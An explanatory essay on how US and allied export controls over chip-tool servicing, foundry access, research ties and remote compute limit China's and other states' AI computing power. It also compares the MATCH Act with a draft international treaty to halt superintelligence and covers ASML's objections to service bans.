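# Export controls on chip maintenance, foundry access and research ties as limits on state AI computing

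## How AI computing power is made, maintained and restricted

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of particular goods, software and knowledge to particular foreigners, or allow it only under licence. Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have used them to limit the computing power China can use for artificial intelligence. Many of the same rules apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under American arms embargoes. The best-known controls cover finished AI chips. A state that cannot buy those chips may try to make its own, but it then depends on foreign engineers to keep its chipmaking machines running, foreign factories to manufacture its designs, and foreign scientific contacts through which its researchers learn. Governments can withhold this help too. Withholding goods or help to limit what another state can do is called denial.

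AI compute is the computing power available for training AI models (adjusting a model's internal numbers by running very large amounts of data through it) and for running them afterwards. Analysts often count it in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of such chips or more, linked together and running for weeks or months.

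### One chip from design to retirement

When a Chinese company develops its own chip for training AI, foreign firms are involved before manufacturing begins. The company's engineers describe the circuits in code, and specialised software turns the code into a layout of tens of billions of transistors. The leading design software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from a division of the German company Siemens.

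Most chip designers own no factory and send their layouts to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The most advanced foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the most advanced in mainland China is SMIC. A Chinese designer can use TSMC only if TSMC accepts the order. SMIC is a Chinese manufacturer, but much of its equipment is foreign.

In a chip factory, or fab, a disc of silicon called a wafer passes through many hundreds of steps over several months. Machines repeatedly lay down thin films, print patterns on them, etch material away, clean the surface and measure the result. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the six largest makers of this equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan. By its count, Chinese firms supplied 9.6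 per cent, by value, of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put the share at 15 per cent. Nearly all of the equipment these Chinese firms supplied was for older types of chip. The fab also uses up imported materials, including photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which machines print the pattern. Chinese producers hold less than 1 per cent of the market for the two types of photoresist that most of these printing machines use, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

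The finished wafer goes to a packaging and testing company (OSAT) or to the foundry's own packaging line. The company or foundry cuts the wafer into chips, discards the faulty ones, and mounts each good processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. These stacks hold the data the processor is working on and deliver it quickly, so that the processor doesn't spend most of its time waiting. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the supply of this memory, so it is another component for which Chinese chip designers largely rely on foreign suppliers.

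Assemblers then fit the packaged chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine, with power supplies, cooling and network cards. A data centre links thousands of servers so that they can work on one model. China has a large server industry, and foreign help matters less at this stage than in chip fabrication.

From then on the chip runs more or less continuously. Technicians replace chips that fail. Operators usually retire the rest after several years, while they are still working, because newer chips do the same computation with less electricity. A state that could not get newer chips would have good reason to keep the old ones running.

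### Printing circuits with light

Lithography has drawn more attention from governments than any other step in chipmaking. A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto the photoresist. Developing the resist then exposes parts of the wafer for etching. A chip has dozens of layers patterned this way.

How fine the pattern can be depends mainly on the light. Lines on a chip usually repeat at regular intervals, and engineers measure fineness by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. For a single exposure the smallest half-pitch is roughly

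k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer, and k is a factor that depends on engineering skill but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The relevant deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). With air between the lens and the wafer, NA cannot exceed 1. Immersion DUV machines put a film of very pure water in the gap, which bends the light more sharply and raises NA to 1.35. The formula then gives a floor of about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines instead shorten the wavelength to 13.5 nm, which lowers the floor to about 10 nm even with a much smaller NA of 0.33. EUV machines are far harder to build because air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the whole optical path has to run through a vacuum and use mirrors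 instead of lenses. ASML is the only company that sells them. According to AI Futures Project, an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers.

Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for generations of chip manufacturing, and no part of a 7 nm chip need measure 7 nm. The finest wiring on such a chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nm, which is well below what one exposure on an immersion machine can print. Chipmakers get round this limit by using several exposures, a method called multipatterning. In the simplest version, they print every second line, then shift the pattern and print the lines in between, so the combined pattern is finer than any single exposure could produce. TSMC began 7 nm production this way in 2018, and analysts widely believe SMIC used the same method for the phone processors it made for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets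 on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*.

The method is expensive because each additional exposure requires more etching, cleaning and measurement. The second set of lines must also land within a few nanometres of its proper place or the circuit fails. Both reduce the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If thirty extra steps each ruined 1 per cent of the chips, only 74 per cent would survive. Immersion machines work well at 28 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. Costs and losses rise steeply from there down to 7 nm, and below 7 nm EUV becomes the practical way to make chips in large volumes.

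In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, and no EUV machine has reached China since. China has had more access to DUV machines, importing about 180 of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. ASML holds 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to AI Futures Project. Dutch rules now block many of the advanced models, but some Chinese buyers can still get the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. A bill before Congress, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would end that access.

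### Two kinds of maintenance

People arguing about "maintenance" in this field often confuse servicing the machines that make chips with repairing the chips and servers that run AI. The two activities have little in common.

Servicing covers everything a toolmaker does for a machine after selling it: installation, calibration, repair, spare parts, software updates and technical advice. Chipmaking machines need it because they drift out of calibration. A lithography machine that placed its patterns correctly last month may be several nanometres out today, which is enough to ruin a wafer over repeated exposures. The big toolmakers therefore run large service businesses. CSIS found that before October 2022 their staff helped Chinese customers plan facilities, install and repair equipment and solve production problems, and also trained the customers' workers. Industry sources told CSIS that the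 toolmakers sometimes did contract research on advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese clients, or jointly with them. As of November 2024, American firms could still lawfully give such help to Chinese fabs making older types of chip.

Technicians repair data centre hardware by finding the faulty part and swapping it for a working one. Fans, power supplies, cables and memory fail, boards overheat, and processors begin to return errors. Nobody can repair a broken transistor inside a processor, so the operator has to replace the whole chip with a spare or with one from a machine it is willing to lose. Chip companies also supply software updates, diagnostic tools and warranty replacements, and a government could order them to stop.

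A fab that loses servicing may produce fewer or worse chips, but the chips it has already sold keep working. Withdrawing outside repair from a data centre may instead slowly reduce its computing power, without affecting chip production.

### How export controls work

The American export control system matters most because nearly every advanced fab uses American machines, parts and software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs it under the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter applies to BIS for a licence to ship a controlled item. Depending on the case, BIS may start from a presumption of refusal or judge the application on its merits. The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States, so its owner may need a licence to send it to another country (a reexport) or hand it to someone else in the same country (an in-country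 transfer).

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on the item. BIS classifies advanced AI chips under the number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023 BIS has controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones.

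Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5", wherever the company operated. Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo, includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains.

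BIS can also restrict exports to specific organisations by putting them on its Entity List. Exports to a listed organisation need a licence, which BIS often refuses. A listing can be limited to certain items. When BIS added SMIC in December 2020, it barred the company from items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below, but SMIC could still buy equipment for making older types of chip.

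The United States uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) to extend its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, such as a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes in Taiwan and sells to a Chinese customer. The seller needs an American licence if the product meets three conditions, even if it has never been in the United States. The product must come directly from controlled American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does; it must be of a type the rule covers; and it must be going to a destination or customer the rule names. Almost every advanced chip meets the first condition because fabs everywhere use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

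BIS has written several versions of the rule for different products and customers. In December 2024 it added two, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory and a clarification of how the controls apply to software keys, the codes that unlock programs (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packagers new duties to check whose chips they were making.

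Two further instruments apply to people. In October 2022, the BIS rule that first restricted advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them across the whole of China also limited what "US persons" may do. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone inside the United States. They need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese fabs, even when every machine and part is foreign. The rule therefore covers an American engineer who services a Japanese machine in an advanced fab in Shanghai, although nothing has crossed the American border. This provision affects the toolmakers' service business most directly.

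The other instrument is the deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technical drawings to a Chinese citizen on its staff, American law treats the disclosure as an export to China, and the company may need a licence before assigning that person to the work. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The same rule applies in university laboratories, with a wide exemption for research intended for publication.

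On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order is printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Its stated reason is that the older term no longer does justice to the technology, but according to the newspaper, Trump wanted to improve AI's poor public image. For now, only the wording has changed. The order gives SI the existing statutory definition of AI, and agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in a BIS rule of November 2026 are therefore the same class of chips that BIS called AI chips a year before. The new term also does not mean what researchers call "superintelligence", a system far more capable than any human.

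### What a state has and what it can add

State compute is the AI compute that a government owns, directs or can commandeer. It includes chips in a military laboratory and those of a state company working to government orders. If a government has enough power over private firms on its territory to take over their data centres when it wants to, those data centres count too. In such a state, the distinction between civilian and government computing depends mostly on what the government has chosen to do so far.

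Covert training means training a large AI model while hiding either the project or the chips it uses from other states. A government might run a secret project in a publicly known data centre, or it might hide the data centre and fill it with chips that appear in no public record. The amount of compute available limits both kinds of covert training, regardless of what other states detect.

At any moment a state has a stock of working chips, and over a year a flow of new ones adds to it:

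stock next year = stock now − chips lost + new chips

In a hypothetical case, a state has 500,000 H100 equivalents, loses 5 per cent of them a year and adds 200,000. After a year it has 675,000. If other states halved its supply of new chips, it would still end the year with 575,000, more than it started with. If they cut off the supply completely and also doubled the rate of loss, it would have 450,000, or nine-tenths of the original stock. Restrictions that begin after a state has built up a large stock can slow its growth long before they much reduce the computing power it already has.

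The levers act on different parts of this sum.

| What other states withhold | Chips the state already has | New chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing of chipmaking machines | No effect | Lower output or yield at domestic fabs, as machines drift and parts wear out |
| Repair and spare parts for AI chips and servers | Faster losses | No effect on the number made |
| Manufacture by foreign foundries | No effect | Loss of chips made abroad to the state's own designs, as soon as orders stop |
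| Research ties | No effect on the number; possibly less skilful use | Slower improvement in domestic designs and machines, years later |

Rented computing does not fit neatly into the table. In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The owner or operator of a foreign data centre also needs American permission to begin such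 a service with chips it installed years ago, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This gives the United States legal control over part of the existing stock of chips that a country's companies use, but only over those they rent abroad. A government would also find those chips the hardest to commandeer, since the data centre's operator can switch them off.

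A state's output of new chips depends on how many chipmaking machines it has and how well they run. A ban on selling new machines leaves the existing ones running, and servicing affects how long they stay useful. CSIS concluded from toolmakers' sales figures and executives' remarks in 2024 that Chinese chipmakers had been buying equipment and spare parts well ahead of need because they expected tighter controls, and that many of the machines were probably still uninstalled. The spare parts would soften the effect of a later ban on servicing, but the uninstalled machines might not, because such a ban would also cover installation.

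## The case for denial

Supporters of denial include American politicians who want to keep their country's lead over China in AI, and some researchers who want no country to build superintelligence and worry about governments that would refuse to stop. Both groups would withhold chipmaking machines from whole countries, though their reasons only partly overlap. In early December 2026, the politicians had a bill close to becoming law. The researchers had drafted a treaty but admitted that no government had the political will to adopt it.

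### Keeping a lead over China

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which Congress set up to investigate threats from the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), set out the politicians' case at length in a report of October 2025. Taken together with statements by the MATCH Act's sponsors, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing power for AI is becoming a source of military power, and the Chinese army plans to use it.
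2. China cannot yet make advanced chips in quantity without machines, parts and servicing from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.
3. A sale to one Chinese chipmaker is in effect a sale to the Chinese state, which owns most of the industry and can give orders to the rest.
4. China will try to replace foreign machines as fast as it can whatever other countries do, so continued sales buy no restraint.
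5. Controls that cover only certain companies, or only American sellers, mostly redirect the trade.

The conclusion is that the United States and its allies should withhold machines, components and servicing from all of China while it still needs them.

Most of the committee's evidence on military use concerns intentions. The Chinese army's doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare relies on heavy computing to track events on the battlefield and help commanders make decisions. The army published close to 3,000 notices of AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, and companies outside the traditional defence industry won most of the contracts. This supports the claim that civilian firms in China do military AI work, but a count of contracts doesn't show how much computing the army uses.

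In 2024 Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion on products and services from five toolmakers: Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, ASML and Tokyo Electron. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022, and it made up 39 per cent of the five companies' worldwide revenue. Together they have an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. To measure dependence on foreign machines, the committee spent eleven months gathering the companies' sales figures for 2022 to early 2025. It assumed the figures were accurate and gave each company a chance to discuss the findings that concerned it. The committee was not looking for illegal sales and did not claim to have found any.

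The $38 billion measures the dependence of the whole Chinese chip industry. It includes machines for making car and appliance chips, and it doesn't separate servicing from sales. It also includes the stockpiling that CSIS noticed in 2024, so it probably overstates what Chinese fabs use in a normal year. Even so, companies that could get equally good machines at home would have had little reason to spend so much abroad.

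The committee found that state-owned enterprises supplied 69 per cent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. A Shenzhen city government agency owns three chipmakers (SwaySure, PST and PXW) as well as SiCarrier, a toolmaker trying to replace ASML and its peers. The committee expected SiCarrier to learn from the foreign machines in the chipmakers' fabs. It is hard to see how a seller could supply commercial customers like these without also helping the state's toolmaking programme.

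Many of the report's figures concern how partial controls redirect trade. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies already on an American restricted list, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56 per cent since 2022, while the two foreign companies' combined total had more than tripled. Part of that rise may reflect a longer list, since Washington added large buyers such as the memory maker YMTC in late 2022. But American sales fell even as the list grew, so the difference between the two groups is probably real.

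Sales also shifted among Chinese buyers. Companies already under restriction accounted for 29 per cent of Lam Research's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 per cent. The committee suspected that new firms were buying what the restricted ones no longer could. After Dutch rules stopped sales of ASML's best immersion machines, Chinese buyers nearly tripled their orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i. China's share of ASML's immersion machines, counted in units, rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

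American policy allowed some of the leakage. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110, refused 22, and either sent the others back without a decision or still had them pending. The approvals were probably for equipment to make older types of chip, which the rules allowed.

The claim that China will build its own machines regardless of export controls rests largely on the timing of its plans and the size of its funding. In 2015, years before any broad controls, a Chinese industrial plan set targets of domestically made immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The state's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, the first in 2014. The committee concluded that tighter controls would not change the government's goals, and that Chinese toolmakers might already have as much money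 as they could usefully spend.

It also argued that a sweeping ban would slow those toolmakers down. They improve their machines by learning from how customers use them, and their main customers, the Chinese fabs, would decline without foreign equipment. Under a narrow ban, the toolmakers can replace one type of machine at a time while the fabs import everything else. Much depends on how quickly the fabs would decline. If they can keep going for years on the machines they already own, an import ban leaves Chinese toolmakers with a large home market and no foreign competition.

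The committee credited existing controls with some success. It cited an American government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in China in 2025, although another analysis put the figure for a single Huawei model at 800,000. It expected American companies to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. It predicted that under a full ban, China's production of advanced chips would "grind to a halt" and the country would eventually use up its stock. In terms of the sum in the previous section, the flow of new chips would fall to zero while losses continued. The committee did not estimate how long the halt in production or the depletion of the stock would take.

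The committee's nine recommendations went well beyond AI chips. It wanted a China-wide ban on every machine that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that modern fabs use, and on their important components. Allies would adopt the same bans, or Washington would impose them through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The committee also called for location trackers in machines that remained legal to sell, a ban on Chinese tools in any fab that uses American or allied ones, more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, and support for the toolmakers.

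The committee proposed restricting servicing indirectly, through American rules that already forbid people to service goods they know were exported illegally. It wanted BIS to announce that advanced Chinese fabs have probably obtained illegally exported machines, or are probably making chips in breach of the rules. Foreign technicians would then need an American licence to work there. BIS would grant one only where servicing was necessary to protect the machine's integrity, as with some lithography machines.

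### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced a bill that would turn much of this programme into law. According to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), published by Ricketts's office, the sponsors wanted to stop Chinese firms from using fronts and subsidiaries to get round company-by-company restrictions, and to stop allied toolmakers from selling and servicing what American ones may not. Ricketts complained that the existing arrangement "puts American companies last". The bill therefore has a commercial purpose as well as a military one, because a toolmaker that has already lost Chinese business to a Japanese rival gains if the rival has to stop too.

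The US House of Representatives draft of 27 March 2026 contains two overlapping bans. One applies throughout every "country of concern" and covers machines that no such country makes in high volume and to the standard of the world's leading product. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other country under an American arms embargo that the Secretary of State adds. The draft lists some machines that must be covered, including every immersion DUV machine, regardless of performance, and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. Plants that foreign companies already run in China are exempt.

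The other ban covers almost everything supplied to particular plants. It applies to any plant in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, again with an exemption for existing foreign-owned ones. It also applies to every plant that belongs to Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or that manufactures at their direction, even if it makes only simple chips. Chinese toolmakers are covered too. The draft names ten, including NAURA, AMEC and SMEE, and its operative clause covers all the others. Sellers would need a licence to supply these plants and toolmakers with any item over which the United States can claim jurisdiction, and officials would have to refuse it. Such items include almost every modern machine, because they include foreign goods with any American content and goods containing a chip that was presumably made with American technology.

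Both bans cover servicing, which the draft defines broadly to include "in-person or remote" work, and training and advice on maintenance as well as repairs. The ban would therefore apply to machines that Chinese companies bought legally years ago. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who diagnosed a fault at SMIC over the internet would need a licence that officials would be required to refuse. The bill's supporters mostly assume, rather than show, how much this would damage the fabs.

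Allies would get a chance to act first. Within 60 days of enactment, American agencies would list the machines and plants concerned and begin talks with allied governments at once. After 90 days they would brief Congress. By day 150 they would have to certify that every allied country that makes such machines had adopted matching controls, or name those that hadn't. The United States would then impose the controls on goods from the named countries. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps towards compliance. If an ally matched the controls later, the United States could lift its controls on that ally's goods, but would have to restore them if the ally backslid. The Act would expire after five years.

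The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8. It allowed 240 days instead of 150 and barred officials from using the waiver to accept allied rules with less practical effect than the American ones, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece opposing the bill. The Senate's version kept the 150 days and the extension of up to 90, so its deadline can also reach 240 days, but officials have to justify the delay.

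The two texts also differ in what officials must do for the controls to take effect. In the March draft, the United States imposes them on allied goods unless officials certify that the allies have complied. In the Senate text, as Amuse on X describes it, officials must first certify that an ally has failed to align, that diplomacy is exhausted and that further delay would do material harm. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could hold off by not certifying this. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reported that the Senate kept the servicing ban, under which repairs, software updates and technical help at the designated Chinese plants would need licences, with a policy of refusal.

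By the summer the bill's supporters had decided to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to include it alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. On 12 November three House committee chairmen publicly called for the same thing, according to Zhang. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in the negotiations between the two chambers. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

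Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, according to people familiar with the talks, the three bills had gone into the package with "minimal changes". As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether the House or the Senate deadline had survived. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had together got a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. Eastland noted that this time the bills had survived the stage at which an administration usually lobbies for changes.

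### Denial to enforce a halt

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligence could lead to human extinction if developers build it before anyone knows how to control it, and that governments shouldn't accept even a 10 per cent chance of this. It argues that a halt has to cover every country because a disaster that began in one would kill people in all of them. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others carry on, the next developer would need perhaps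 a couple of years. Countries that stopped would therefore need a way to keep the means of AI development from those that hadn't.

Under their draft, the United States and China would jointly lead a coalition that other states would be encouraged to join. The two leaders would each have a veto. Members would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

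Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, members would move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared, monitored sites. The number sixteen follows from the training limits. An H100 running at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret group small enough to escape the rule would therefore be too slow to be useful for a banned run. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers to find much larger groups, which would be worth hiding.

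Inspectors would monitor new chips from fabrication until installation, and any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the supply chain is narrow, with TSMC alone making about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. They accept that China's own supply chain is an emerging exception.

The restrictions on research are the most sweeping part of the draft, and they bind members as well as outsiders. Members would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training across scattered small sites, or improves AI chips or how fabs make them. They could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish such work, wherever it took place. Medical, scientific and industrial applications would remain allowed. The restrictions are based on an estimate that better methods cut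 the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips, and limits on hardware would become ineffective unless the research stopped too.

States outside the coalition would face a presumption of denial on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Ordinary chips of the 28 nm generation or finer, and the machines that make them, could go to these states only with the coalition's permission. Outsiders might still rent monitored computing inside member countries, although the commentary also allows for a ban on that. If an outside state kept working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, take pre-emptive action in self-defence. The article on chip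 production does not cover servicing machines that an outsider already owns. The same reasoning would seem to require a ban on servicing too, since a state with a working fab could otherwise keep making unmonitored chips with members' help.

### Where the aims conflict

According to both proposals, advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, a few companies in friendly countries control the means of making them, and rules that leave out one supplier or one customer will fail. Both sides also think time is short. The Select Committee fears that China will learn to make its own machines, and Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks may loosen the longer governments wait.

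The MATCH Act's sponsors see China as a rival to hold back, and their purpose is to preserve America's technological lead. The draft treaty would instead make China one of two founding members and hold American and Chinese companies to the same limits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

They differ as much on how denial should end. The House Select Committee on the CCP would continue it unless China "entirely adjusts its military posture" and improves its human rights record, which amounts to asking for a different foreign policy and a different kind of government. The March draft of the MATCH Act gives China no way to end the controls by changing its behavior. Controls on an ally's goods end when the ally adopts its own, and the whole Act expires after five years. Kim wanted the Act to show the world that American export controls are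 "enduring". Under the draft treaty, a state can escape denial by joining and accepting inspection. Sales of AI chips to members would have a presumption of approval, and the authors count access to chips as a reason to join.

Even members would not have full access to chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its own factories and then leave, so they would require both the United States and China to approve every transfer of such equipment, even between members. Read literally, this would let the Chinese government block the delivery of a lithography machine to a fab in Arizona, which few supporters of the MATCH Act would accept.

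A threat to withhold technology gives a government a reason to change course only if it expects relief when it does. The United States traded such relief in 2025, when President Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended controls to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies, as Amuse on X recounts. Presidents can make such trades with regulations, but a statute that tells officials to refuse licences is much harder to bargain away. That favours the MATCH Act for someone who wants a lasting lead, but gives someone who wants China to help stop the race more reason for doubt. The Act would use up the coalition's main means of pressure on a state it needs as a member. If the Act also drove China to build a complete supply chain of its own, a later treaty could rely on fewer foreign suppliers to enforce a halt.

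## The case against denial

Few opponents of the MATCH Act want to sell China everything. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, accepts that a supplier can release a technology too quickly, but he objects to cutting a customer off completely, and above all to withdrawing service from machines the customer already has.

### Service as a source of control

Fouquet made his case in November 2026 while discussing export controls with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at an event held by the American news company Semafor. 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, reported his remarks in Chinese translation for the news site Guancha. Fouquet said controls should strike a balance, because customers who are refused a technology altogether stop relying on the supplier and work on developing their own. 驱动之家's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), a post on a Chinese news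 portal, reports that he compared such a customer to someone left in a desert who will hurry to plant a garden if his food deliveries are cut off.

He applied this to servicing, arguing that ASML knows a machine's true condition while its engineers maintain it. If they leave, he said, the machine may keep running, but ASML loses control of it and someone else would immediately start servicing it under another brand. Fouquet said this had already happened to machines made by some of ASML's peers, and that the fabs using them were still running normally. In 王's account he named neither the companies nor the fabs, so the claim is hard to check.

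"Control" could mean that ASML knows what is happening to a machine, or that it can influence what the owner does with it. There is better evidence that ASML knows, though the clearest example concerns EUV machines, which China doesn't have. In 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML whether one had reached China anyway. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that the company answered with a document accounting for 314 machines in use and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. ASML claimed that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in any of the machines, and that customers could not move one without its help.

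But this knowledge belongs to a company, and governments have to trust the company to share it. According to Hindustan Times' *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned*, senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence of bad faith by ASML, including exports to China of equipment specific to EUV machines. ASML denied the allegation, and the officials declined to show proof.

The evidence for influence is weaker. In 2024 ASML could still install and service nearly everything it had sold in China, but that did not stop Chinese fabs from using its DUV machines for advanced work. SMIC now uses them to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. ASML might still influence its customers by threatening to leave, and the MATCH Act would end that influence by carrying out the threat. Yet if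 another company could step in at once and keep the fabs running, as Fouquet says, the threat never gave ASML much influence. His argument is more consistent as a claim about knowledge alone, that under a ban the West would lose its view of the machines and gain little.

### Learning the machines from the inside

*Lithography War: Never Interrupt the Enemy…* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) makes a different argument for keeping ASML in China. @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who reports thirty years in chip lithography, wants the West to keep "full control over global chip production" and thinks the MATCH Act would throw it away. The title alludes to a maxim, attributed to Napoleon, about not interrupting an enemy who is making a mistake. The article argues that China's mistake is to treat lithography like the other chipmaking machinery it has already copied.

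The argument starts with Nikon, the Japanese company that, like ASML, makes immersion machines. @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's machines as good as ASML's, but Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs because ASML controls the specification those fabs buy to. A Chinese newcomer would meet the same barrier as long as Chinese fabs could buy some ASML machines. Meanwhile, the chips those fabs make would gradually become obsolete, so the argument concludes that Washington has no reason to hurry.

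A ban on sales and servicing would remove the barrier. An estimated 350 ASML immersion machines, worth over $25 billion, operate in China. Once ASML's staff had to leave, Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter the lithography business, could service the machines and take them apart. It could also hire ASML's local staff, according to Hindustan Times. @lithos_graphein thinks the data the machines produce would be worth even more than their parts. ASML uses these data to improve its designs, and the fabs running the machines can't see them. With the data, a Chinese toolmaker could learn how to develop such a machine as well as how to copy one.

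The stated size of the fleet is roughly right. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that favours the ban, counted 343 machines imported between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. It is unclear how many still work.

The analogy with Nikon is less convincing. No government can order TSMC or Samsung to buy from Nikon, but China's government owns many of the fabs a Chinese toolmaker would sell to. It could accept worse chips for several years to give that toolmaker practice. It could also have taken apart one of the 343 machines to reverse engineer it at any time. Secrets have also leaked while ASML was present. CSIS cites a 2023 report in the Dutch newspaper NRC that a man who stole ASML technology had gone to work for Huawei. A service ban would still give Chinese engineers much more to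 work with, especially if the machine data are as valuable as @lithos_graphein believes, but outsiders cannot easily test that belief.

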